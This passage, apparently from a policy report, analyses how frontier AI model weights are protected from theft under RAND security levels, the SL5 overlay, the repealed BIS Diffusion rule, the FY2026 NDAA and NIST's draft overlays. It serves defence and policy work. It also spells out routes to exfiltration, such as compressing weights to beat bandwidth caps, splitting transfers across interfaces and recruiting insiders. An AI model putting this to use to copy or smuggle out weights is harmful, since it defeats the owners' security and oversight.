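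RAND scored how likely each attack is to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Bribery or persuasion scores four out of five for an OC3 attacker, a 60 to 80 percent chance of success. Finding a less secure copy of the data scores five out of five for both classes of state attacker, a chance of more than 80 percent. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, but they suggest that a developer should look for forgotten checkpoints and shorten its access list before paying for stronger encryption.

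### RAND's control tables for weights

RAND's later lifecycle guide is simpler and does not grade its measures by attacker. RAND's full table for weights has 19 controls, and five of them call for encryption or other cryptographic protection, including hardware-based encryption of stored weights. Other controls in the table restrict access by role, separate the systems that process weights from the rest of the network, and require a central inventory of models in use. A shorter table on RAND's deployment page has six controls, all on encryption, access or storage.

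Neither table includes a control on logging reads of the weights. A developer using only these tables could cover SC-28 and AC-3 but miss AU-12, leaving no record to search after a theft like Ding's. The 2024 report is a better guide on logging because it includes an access log even at SL1.

### Why know-how is harder to protect than a file

The techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to cover them. The paper identifies 44 attacks, again in nine categories, and defines five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker.

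This knowledge can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stole two years of a rival's progress would need only an eighth as much computing power to reach the same performance.

A developer can keep a checkpoint on a few guarded servers, but an idea is spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who use it. Some ideas fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Under SC-28 a developer can encrypt the document that describes a new training method, and under AC-3 it can limit who opens the document, but neither control applies when a researcher explains the method to a friend at a conference, and AU-12 would not record the conversation. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated such human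 and organizational weaknesses as highly exploitable by every class of attacker, including amateurs.

The main proposed remedy is compartmentalization, dividing projects so that few people know a whole technique and few systems hold it. The two lowest levels mostly involve ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and a programme to detect insider threats. The top two may require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers would probably feel these restrictions more than those on weights, because they constantly discuss ideas but seldom need to copy a checkpoint.

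Weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so protecting insights also requires suitable protection for the weights. The security levels for weights and insights don't have to match. A company that expects thieves to target its weights could reasonably choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

### The SL5 standard as an overlay

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company would do the slow preparation early so that it could activate the full protection within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of the group's standard with advice from security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, though the contributors did not necessarily endorse the result.

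Version 0.1 is an overlay on SP 800-53. It repeats NIST's text for each control it covers, fills in some of the details that NIST leaves to the organization, and adds guidance for AI companies. For example, NIST's control SC-29 requires a diverse set of technologies in components that the organization names. The overlay names the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings and requires at least two from different manufacturers, connected one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

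The complete overlay is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. Impact Level 6 incorporates FedRAMP High, which contains the base versions of SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12. Thiergart and colleagues therefore concentrate on what a company would have to add, and plan to publish the detailed mapping in later versions.

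Version 0.1 has no audit section because it covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and a company can turn on logging much sooner. Other controls do include a few logging duties. For instance, staff must log everything that escorted visitors do in secure areas, and the company must keep a tamper-evident record as it checks that its accelerators are genuine. But a developer using version 0.1 alone would not know which reads of a checkpoint to log, how long to keep the records or who should review them.

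### Two people for weights and keys

The SL5 overlay includes AC-3(2), the two-person rule that no FedRAMP class requires, and emphasizes applying it to operations that involve protected models or the keys that encrypt them. Covering the keys is important because if copying a checkpoint takes two people but releasing its key takes only one, a dishonest key administrator who obtains an encrypted copy, perhaps from a backup, could decrypt the weights alone.

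At least one of the two people involved in any operation on weights must be a "custodian", the most sensitive of five categories of staff. Custodians go through background checks and interviews, and the company screens them again every 13 months. They also accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they may do after they leave. An attacker who recruited two ordinary researchers would therefore still need a custodian.

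The company can enforce the rule with an approval system or with split knowledge, in which two people each hold part of a secret and neither part works alone. Split knowledge is harder to bypass because an administrator who controls the approval software still lacks the other half of the secret.

The overlay lets the company decide which commands need two people. A company could require two approvals to export a checkpoint but only one to change the software that loads it, and the second person would then offer little protection. An assessor should ask for the list of commands and look for unlisted ones that have the same effect.

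### Keys inside the accelerator

For SC-28(3), which covers protected storage for keys, Thiergart and colleagues choose a hardware-protected store. They require each AI accelerator that handles protected weights to have its own secure component for keys, which the host computer cannot read.

This goes further than keeping the key-encryption key in a cloud provider's HSM, where ordinary software still decrypts the file. Under the SL5 design, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator:

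1. The accelerator proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and shows that it is running approved firmware.
2. The encrypted weights arrive through the host computer, which cannot read them.
3. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory.
4. It decrypts the weights with a key from its secure component and does the computation.
5. It encrypts the results before it lets the host read that memory again.

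An intruder with full control of the host would then get only encrypted data. The accelerators also encrypt what they send to one another, so someone tapping the cable between two chips would get nothing readable.

The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. Engineers have to include these features before the design goes to the factory, so a company can't add them later with a software update. Someone who altered the chip during manufacture could add a way around every other protection. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the memory block works and that the chips reject unsigned code. These tests can catch a feature that doesn't work, but might well miss one that someone secretly added.

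### Weight enclaves

Under the SL5 design, a company does its most sensitive work on a network with no internet connection. The network can cover several buildings, including research offices, if they all meet the physical security rules. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas for the systems that need direct access to weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal activity all happen in an enclave.

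Only software that the company has tested and signed can run inside the enclave, and staff can't write and run code there interactively. The researcher who wants to examine the example model's internal activity would write her analysis program outside the enclave, submit it for testing and signing, and receive the results afterwards, instead of opening the checkpoint for eight hours. A thief using her account would have to get a program that copies weights through the same review.

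AI models that carry out research get more freedom outside the enclave. A model running inside the enclave can propose an experiment and write its code, but the experiment runs in a confined environment on the wider network, where there are no protected weights to steal. This suits a company whose AI agents run thousands of experiments, too many for human reviewers to check.

Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the outgoing link must travel on encrypted drives. This could prevent a company from training one model across several data centres, because training systems normally exchange updates after every step, often within seconds. For the example model, one full set of updates at two bytes per weight is another 2 terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one exchange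 a day by drive, but they list the problem among their main open questions.

### What a bandwidth cap does to 2 terabytes

For SC-7(10), the exfiltration control that FedRAMP requires only in Class D, Thiergart and colleagues specify hardware that limits how much data can leave an enclave each second. The limit is meant to hold even if an attacker has defeated every other defense without being noticed, including encryption, permissions and logs, which all depend on software or people behaving as expected.

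The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. The 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits:

2,000,000,000,000 × 8 = 16,000,000,000,000 bits

At 1 megabit per second, copying the full file takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Version 0.1 does not set a speed, so the caps below are only illustrative. The last two columns cover cases where a thief needs only part of the file.

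| Outgoing cap | Full model, 2 TB | Compressed to 4 bits per weight, 500 GB | A quarter of the compressed model, 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 1.3 years | 116 days |

A cap of 1 gigabit per second offers little protection. At 100 kilobits per second, the full model would probably be obsolete before a thief finished copying it. The hackers who read Microsoft-hosted email went unnoticed for 31 days. In that time, a thief limited to 100 kilobits per second could copy about 33 gigabytes, less than 2 percent of the example model.

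Compression weakens this protection considerably. RAND warns that models often still work well at 4 bits per weight, which makes the example file four times smaller. Many large models also contain specialised sections, called experts, and use only some of them for each input, so a thief might get dangerous capabilities from a quarter of the weights. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory, and to set the cap accordingly.

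The cap would do little to protect a smaller model. If a future model with 20 billion weights were worth protecting at this level, a 4-bit copy would take up 10 gigabytes, and an attacker could extract it under the slowest cap in about nine days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if protected models are much larger than the outputs the company needs, and they call for other controls if they are not.

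The cap also has to cover every way out. It does not stop someone from carrying a drive through the door, so the standard adds guards, escorts and double doors. The cap does not protect small secrets either. A 32-byte key passes through a 100-kilobit-per-second link in about three milliseconds, so a thief who had stolen one of the encrypted drives that travel between enclaves could get its key over the link. If Ding's 14,000 pages came to 2.8 gigabytes, they would pass through the same link in less than three days.

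RAND had proposed similar limits in 2024. At SL4, it suggests limiting all continuous connections together to about 5 percent of the model's size per year. For the example, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of 25 kilobits per second, a quarter of the slowest speed in the table. At SL3, for researchers who run their own code on the weights, it suggests less than 1 percent a year.

Some of RAND's other examples are too generous for a 2-terabyte model. RAND suggests, for example, that each approved researcher could receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. Together, these researchers could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30 times the 1 percent limit and more than the whole model at 4 bits per weight. A developer should set the total output limit first and then divide it among researchers.

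### Research speed, cost and feasibility

A slow link makes it very hard to sell access to the model. Suppose 10,000 customers are using it at once, each receiving 50 tokens (word fragments) per second at 4 bytes per token. The answers alone need 16 megabits per second, and a thief with that much capacity could copy the full model in 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid this problem by designing for a company whose AI systems do most of its research. They expect such a company to get more value from using the model internally than from serving customers. The company could also save capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

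For models that serve the public, RAND suggests a device like a hardware security module (HSM) that holds the weights and can only run or fine-tune the model. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. Until one exists, a company might have to keep its best model for internal use and sell a less sensitive one.

Even for internal use, RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. The effect on legitimate work depends heavily on the task. A researcher who needs a test score can wait for a few bytes, but one who studies a model's internal activity may generate terabytes. She could do most of her analysis inside the enclave, but each new program would have to be tested and signed first. If that took a day, exploring an idea in ten small steps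 could take two weeks instead of an afternoon.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that good interfaces make this choice easier, because most researchers can do their work without being able to copy the weights. That seems right for routine evaluations but is less convincing for research on a model's internals, where RAND notes that popular tools require full access to the weights.

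The cost of reaching higher security levels is hard to judge in advance, but it clearly rises steeply. A company can reach SL2 mostly with standard products, while SL5 needs shielded buildings, specially designed chips, armed guards and a vetting programme. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a company doesn't have to accept SL5's daily restrictions now, but can pay early for the items that take a long time to put in place so that it can still choose SL5 later. This argument is reasonable for chip features, which the company can leave unused, but weaker for a data centre, where it pays for the shielding whether or not it ever activates SL5.

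Some of RAND's experts said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. One expert told RAND that even on classified networks, which are supposed to have no outside connection, automated tests found about 300 unintended communications a year. The best argument for the SL5 design is that it doesn't rely on isolation alone. If an enclave accidentally connected to the internet, a hardware cap on its only outgoing link would still limit the loss.

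Thiergart and colleagues list three main uncertainties: whether private companies can vet staff well enough without access to government records and powers, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, and whether a long-distance link can be secure against a state even with two encryption devices in a row. Their other open questions include what the bandwidth limit should be, whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, and whether state laws in California and Illinois allow the staff monitoring they propose.

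Under version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager can certify that its buildings comply, whereas a government body certifies classified facilities. That officer may be under pressure to approve a building the company has already paid for. The company could bring in outside assessors, as FedRAMP providers must, but assessors used to ordinary cloud services may have little experience with radio shielding or the inside of an AI chip.

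## US government rules and guidance that apply the controls to AI

RAND's levels and the SL5 overlay bind only the companies that choose to adopt them. In January 2025 the US government issued a regulation that made FedRAMP High the minimum standard for some data centres holding advanced AI models. It never enforced the regulation, and formally repealed it in November 2026. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set security requirements for the AI it buys, and NIST is writing voluntary guidance that adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI.

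### The AI Diffusion rule

The 2025 regulation came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology. It was officially the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the AI Diffusion rule. It mainly limited exports of advanced AI chips. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, it also added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers don't publish the weights. This control, entry 4E091 on the export control list, applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

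Sending weights to a server in another country can count as an export. If the example model had been above the threshold, its US developer would have needed a licence or an exemption to run it in the company's own data centre in Singapore. BIS (2025) exempted companies based in the US or a listed close ally if they stored the weights in a facility that met three sets of security requirements.

The same requirements applied to "validated end users", companies with BIS's standing approval to receive advanced chips at data centres abroad. They had to certify that they would comply by 15 January 2026.

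The first set of requirements appears to be the closest the US government has come to applying SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12 to model weights by law. Data centres had to comply with SP 800-53 in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High", the level now called Class D. That included all three controls, although BIS didn't list them by number.

BIS named nine further controls, including AC-3(7), which is role-based access control, and others covering penetration tests of the building, round-the-clock guards and a security operations centre. The nine did not include AC-3(2), the two-person rule, so a data centre could have complied while letting one approved employee open the weights alone.

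FedRAMP focuses on federal customer data. BIS filled the gap this leaves by telling data centres to treat advanced model weights as a type of information in their own right, and to rate them High for confidentiality, integrity and availability under FIPS 199, the federal standard for rating how much harm a loss of each would do. Even a data centre with no government customers would have had to protect the example checkpoint as carefully as a federal agency protects its most sensitive unclassified data. The same rating applied to "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training", the kind of knowledge that the insight security levels are meant to protect.

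With that rating, an operator could hardly have listed only its customers' conversations as the information to protect under SC-28. The availability rating is harder to justify. High availability usually means more backups and a second site, which give a thief more copies to target. A developer might reasonably rate its weights High for confidentiality and integrity but accept a few days' delay in recovering an old checkpoint.

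An outside assessor had to attest to a data centre's compliance every year, although the data centre did not need a FedRAMP certificate. The assessor had to be recognised by FedRAMP and have already taken a cloud provider through certification at High. BIS could request the attestation and audit the records and facilities itself. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approval and be refused further chips.

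### What the rule added for weights

Besides using the catalogue, BIS made two pieces of voluntary government guidance into conditions in its second set of requirements. These were the National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI systems securely and CISA's related cybersecurity goals. BIS also added three rules written for model weights.

The first required operators to keep the weights on "dedicated devices not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations". Ordinary cloud storage such as S3 keeps many customers' files on shared hardware. A developer that put the example checkpoint in an encrypted S3 bucket would probably have failed this requirement, even if it managed its keys well.

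The second rule covered every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. The operator had to work out how fast each interface needed to send data out, monitor the actual rate and block anything faster.

The third applied to any interface fast enough to let someone extract the weights in six months or less. Such an interface could give access only through a narrow, well-defined API, for instance one that only runs or fine-tunes the model, and the operator had to review the API thoroughly for ways to extract the model. For the example 2-terabyte checkpoint, taking six months as 182.5 days, the threshold works out as:

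16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 1.01 million bits per second

A service that sends answers to 10,000 customers at once needs about 16 megabits per second. This is well above the threshold, so the service would have needed a narrow API, which customers of such services already use. The rule would have changed more for researchers who study the model's internal activity. They could have kept direct access to the weights only if the operator limited the data leaving each session to less than about 1 megabit per second. That rate is plenty for text and test scores, but sending out a terabyte of recorded activity would take about three months.

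The threshold gave less protection against a thief who compressed the file first, because a 4-bit copy could have left in 46 days without exceeding it. BIS did not specify which version of the model an operator should use in the calculation. The test also applied to each interface separately, so ten interfaces sending 900 kilobits per second each would all have been under the threshold, but a thief who used them together could have copied the full model in about three weeks. RAND's suggested limit for SL4 avoids this by covering all continuous connections together, and for this model it is 40 times lower.

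BIS required operators to "generate logs and other records of usage", including the use of outside APIs and of fine-tuning mechanisms. These logs would have recorded who used the model, but BIS did not specifically require a record each time someone read the stored weights, and FedRAMP High leaves that choice to the provider. Unless the operator had chosen to log reads, an engineer with permission to read the checkpoint could have copied it to another machine inside the data centre without leaving a record. The rate monitoring might have caught the engineer later, when the data left the building.

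Operators also had to keep all records connected with the conditions for five years. If those records included the logs, this period was twice the 30 months that the White House set for federal agencies in 2021. The conditions set a 30-day deadline for reporting chips stolen in transit, but no specific deadline for reporting stolen weights.

The third set of requirements dealt with staff. Operators had to plan how to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China, or of another country under a US arms embargo, were not supposed to enter unescorted. People who had worked for companies based in those countries needed extra checks. Operators also needed a programme for detecting insider threats. Linwei Ding's case suggests that this programme would matter more than the vetting, because he joined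 Google in 2019 and pitched his company to investors in Beijing four years later, which a check of his previous employers could not have revealed.

The rule's largest limit was geographic. A US developer had no duty to meet any of these conditions if it kept its weights in the US and didn't want the standing approval. Its most capable unreleased model was probably in that position. BIS also exempted intentional publication, so a company like Meta could still release a model's weights publicly.

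### How the rule ended

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and companies were due to start complying on 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department, under President Trump, announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether Commerce should have submitted its announcement about the Diffusion rule to Congress as a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the plan to rescind the Diffusion rule was not yet a final action, because Commerce had not taken the formal steps and the rule was still part of the Code of Federal Regulations. But GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Congress had a right to review. The deadline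 for the security conditions, 15 January 2026, passed during this period.

Commerce completed the repeal on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion rule, stating that it "has never been enforced". The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) that this removed most of the rule, including the 4E091 entry for model weights. The two surviving parts, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips, do not protect weights.

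The investment writer Michael Gayed reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) that BIS also deleted the definition of "model weights" from the regulations and removed the two routes through which the security conditions applied, the exemption for weights and the approval scheme for data centres.

With the new rule, BIS instead wants to stop companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from renting large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. The rule requires data centre operators and chip exporters to investigate their customers. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, but exempts chips destined for US-based companies if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The developer with a data centre in Singapore now must complete paperwork for its chips but does not need a licence under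 4E091 for its weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, so commenters can still ask BIS to restore the security conditions.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion rule, so there is no record of how its conditions worked. Nobody knows whether assessors could have checked output rates reliably, or how many data centres would have failed.

### What Congress ordered for the Pentagon

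The main binding measure still in force is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defence authorization act that became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems the department acquires.

Section 1513 covers an acquired system and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. The definition lists the source code, the "numerical parameters (including model weights)", details of the methods and algorithms used, the data, and the software used to evaluate the system. It therefore includes most of the training artefacts a thief might want along with the weights.

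Congress told the Pentagon to draw on existing documents "including the NIST Special Publication 800 series", which contains SP 800-53 among others, but did not name SP 800-53 itself. It also told the Pentagon to build on its existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks the security of defence contractors. That scheme relies largely on SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements that NIST derived from SP 800-53, with its own versions of the rules on stored data, permissions and audit records. A contractor might eventually have to meet those versions for its weights without seeing SC-28, AC-3 or AU-12 in its contract.

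The framework has to cover insider threats, tampering, supply chains, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems or data. Congress did not specify encryption, lists of permitted users or logs of reads. The strictest level of requirements, for the most capable AI systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which are used in intelligence work, military command and weapons. That level is more demanding than FedRAMP High and closer to the SL5 overlay.

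Section 1513 also differs from FedRAMP in that its scope depends on whether the weights belong to a system the Pentagon has acquired. If the Pentagon bought the example model, the framework could cover its earlier checkpoints and training code, even on a research cluster that no government user uses. It would also cover cloud companies, because Congress included contractors that store or host such systems. The developer's next model would not be covered until the Pentagon acquired it, although it might well share a cluster and much of its code with the first.

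Contractors have no direct duty under section 1513. The Pentagon must first write the framework and then amend its purchasing regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. Congress set no deadline for either step and asked only for a progress update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. A developer can check whether the requirements bind it by looking for the amendment to the purchasing regulations and for security terms in its own contract.

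Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh security against the harm of slowing AI development, and to tailor the requirements narrowly to what each contractor does. Contractors can cite these instructions to resist measures such as isolated networks or signed analysis programs. The instructions could also improve the rules if they stop the Pentagon from applying the same long list of requirements to a small logistics model and to a system that can find new ways to break into computers.

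A companion provision, section 1512, requires a comprehensive cybersecurity and governance policy for all AI systems used within the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The policy must address risks such as data poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and unauthorized access. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) sets firmer dates than section 1513, with the policy due within 180 days and a report due by 31 August 2026.

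### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is working on a version of SP 800-53 for AI. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The renaming did not alter documents NIST had already issued.

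NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which estimates outcomes from past data
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

Most of these use cases concern organizations that use AI. A hospital that fine-tunes a model needs to protect its patients' data and prevent tampering with the results, but the weights may be of little value to anyone else. The use case for developers is closest to protecting a frontier model's weights. As of 20 October 2026, it had no published draft, and the only overlay text listed on the project page was an outline for predictive AI from January.

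NIST is behind schedule. In its January outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue full drafts of an overview and the predictive AI volume by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. The volume for developers, NISTIR 8605C, was to come later, and NIST expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

The outline is a discussion document, and NIST describes its list of controls as incomplete, but it indicates how the agency is approaching the task. NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on AI, matches each attack to controls in SP 800-53, identifies the controls an organization should already have, and adapts the rest. The outline's two examples are a model that predicts when machines will need maintenance and a model that screens job applicants.

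NIST assumes that the organization has rated its AI system as moderate impact under FIPS 199 and has already implemented the moderate baseline, which includes SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12. A moderate rating is sensible for the two examples, since the theft of a maintenance model would rarely be a disaster, but it is much too low for a frontier model. BIS rated advanced weights High on all three measures. The rating affects which protections against theft are required. For example, FedRAMP requires exfiltration tests only at its highest level. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and plans to revisit it.

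The overlay adds to the baseline, so NIST may still consider a control necessary even if the outline omits it. NIST lists SC-28, AC-3, AU-2 (which events to log) and AU-6 (reviewing the logs) as candidates for inclusion but gives no draft text for them. AU-12 is not on the list, presumably because NIST sees no need to change it for AI. The outline therefore contains no advice yet on encrypting checkpoints or logging who reads them.

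The outline has draft text for 11 controls, three of which are relevant to weights. The most useful is AC-6, least privilege. NIST says it applies to people and to "non-human identities", including services and AI agents. NIST suggests giving training pipelines and the services that run the model "unique, non-shared identities", and restricting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. If a developer followed this advice, 60 researchers could no longer submit jobs under one "checkpoint-reader" account that opens every checkpoint. However, the draft only says that organizations "consider" assigning separate identities.

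The draft text for SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, is less suitable for a frontier developer. NIST applies it to a model's deployment and maintenance but not its training, reasoning that the impact of exfiltration "may be lower during development and training activities", when ordinary IT security may be able to prevent it. That is plausible for the job-screening model, but the impact may be higher during training for a developer like OpenAI or Anthropic, because the training cluster holds the newest checkpoints before any customer has seen them.

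NIST also gives SC-7(10) a different meaning from the one it has in network security. The draft covers information that leaks through use of the model, for example when an attacker feeds it inputs designed to draw out its training data, and the suggested tests look for that kind of attack. The SL5 overlay uses the control to limit how fast data can leave a building. Two companies could therefore both report that they had implemented SC-7(10) for AI when one had tested its chatbot's answers and the other had installed a hardware limit on its network.

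SI-4(2), on automated monitoring, comes closest to the subject of AU-12. NIST wants monitoring tools to track interactions with all the data and algorithms used in training, and "all activity associated with the model once deployed". Read literally, this would include each time someone opened the weights file. NIST explains the purpose mainly in terms of attacks through the model's inputs and outputs, so an organization could easily monitor prompts and forget to monitor where the weights are stored.

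NIST suggests a value for a blank in the text of only one of the 11 controls, recommending vulnerability scans when a system is deployed and after significant changes to the model. If an overlay for developers explained why weights matter but left the blanks in SC-28, AU-2 and AU-12 empty, it would add little to the catalogue.

### Guidance for developers and two outside mappings

While the overlay is pending, developers can find NIST's advice on weights in SP 800-218A, published in 2024. It sets out secure software practices for generative AI and for powerful models with both civilian and military uses. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it identifies the model artefacts that are critical for security and good practices for securing them.

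SP 800-218A includes a practice for protecting all model weights from unauthorized access and modification. It recommends keeping weights separate from training data, limiting access to those who need it, and continuously monitoring the weights' integrity and, for closed models, their confidentiality. It also recommends further measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by several people and isolated networks. These recommendations overlap with much of SC-28, AC-3(2) and the SL5 overlay, but they lack control numbers and values that an assessor could test.

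NIST's planned overlay for developers would provide the missing mapping from the controls in SP 800-53 to the artefacts and practices in SP 800-218A, and to NIST's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. For example, "approval by several people" might become AC-3(2), dual authorization, with checkpoint export specified as the action that requires it.

Two groups outside NIST have tried to connect the catalogue to AI. One is MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Its 2025 framework, SAFE-AI, ties SP 800-53 controls to threats against AI systems. Like NIST's overlays, it starts with attacks and maps them to controls. This helps an organization check that it has at least one control for each known attack, but is less helpful for deciding how strong each control should be.

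A 2025 risk-management profile for general-purpose AI, by Anthony Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, bases its guidance on the asset being protected instead. For weights that a developer has not released, it cites SC-28 and NIST's high-impact baseline. The profile therefore recommended the same level that BIS required by regulation in the same month. It also covers unreleased models on a developer's own cluster, which FedRAMP and the Diffusion rule usually left out.

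The table compares what the documents ask for.

| Document | Encryption of weights | Access to weights | Logging | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule | Through FedRAMP High, with weights rated High | Role-based permissions, dedicated devices, limits on output | Records of usage; monitoring of output rates | Law until November 2026, but BIS never enforced it |
| Defence act, section 1513 | Left to the Pentagon's framework | Left to the framework, which must address insiders and theft | Continuous monitoring and incident reports, with no details | The Pentagon now; contractors once contract rules require it |
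| NIST's outline for predictive AI | SC-28 is a candidate, without draft text | Separate identities for services and agents; AC-3 is a candidate | Monitoring under SI-4(2); AU-2 and AU-6 are candidates | No |
| SP 800-218A | An example of a measure in proportion to risk | Least privilege; approval by several people as an example | Continuous monitoring of the weights | No |
| Berkeley risk profile | SC-28 for unreleased weights | AC-3, through the high-impact baseline | AU-12, through the high-impact baseline | No |

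None of the five documents specifically calls for developers to log every successful read of their weights. Most mention encryption and access limits because these are familiar measures, but all five leave the choice of which events to log to someone else.

### A general catalogue or new controls for AI

BIS, Congress and NIST all chose to build on existing controls. NIST argues that the security of AI systems is "closely intertwined" with that of the computers they run on, and that many organizations already have the staff and processes to implement SP 800-53. Real thefts support this, since AI-specific controls would have made no difference to Ding's uploads or the Microsoft breach.

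Reusing FedRAMP controls also lets the government rely on existing assessors. BIS could require yearly attestations from the first day because FedRAMP had spent more than a decade accrediting assessors. A new catalogue would need its own tests and trained assessors, and companies would have to certify themselves until those existed, as they can under version 0.1 of the SL5 standard.

The main argument for new controls is that general ones miss what is unusual about weights. A model is one very large, valuable file that software reads constantly and customers use through a public interface. BIS evidently thought FedRAMP High was not enough, since it added the rules on dedicated devices and output rates. But those additions don't all require new controls. Thiergart and colleagues put their own limit on outgoing data under SC-7(10), and a developer could add a rule on dedicated devices to its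 existing controls on separating systems. In these cases the catalogue already has a suitable control and lacks only the number or list that goes in it.

The argument for a new control is stronger for extraction or imitation through the public interface, where AC-3 has no unauthorized request to block. NIST's outline addresses this problem with controls written for network leaks and denial-of-service attacks, and the result is hard to follow. An assessor who knows how to look for an unapproved file transfer may not know how many prompts it takes to copy a model's behaviour. A new control could require an estimate of that number and a limit based on it. NIST has invited reviewers to propose controls that SP 800-53 does not contain.

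New controls would probably take a long time to write. NIST announced its overlays in August 2025, and 14 months later it had published only one outline, for the kind of AI whose weights are least likely to interest a foreign state. A new catalogue of controls would hardly be faster, and AI developers change their systems every few months. The practical course is to use the existing controls now against direct copying, with strict settings for weights, and to write new controls only for attacks through the model's inputs and outputs.

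Anyone who writes such a rule should be careful about citing other documents, because those documents can change. The Diffusion rule cited the requirements "associated with FedRAMP High". FedRAMP has since withdrawn its list of components on which providers must encrypt data, and has set an end date for new Rev5 certifications. If the Diffusion rule had survived, its encryption requirement might have weakened in 2026 without any decision by BIS, and within a year its benchmark would have been closed to new applicants. A regulator or customer can avoid this by putting the required values in its own text, including which checkpoints the developer must encrypt and which reads it must log.
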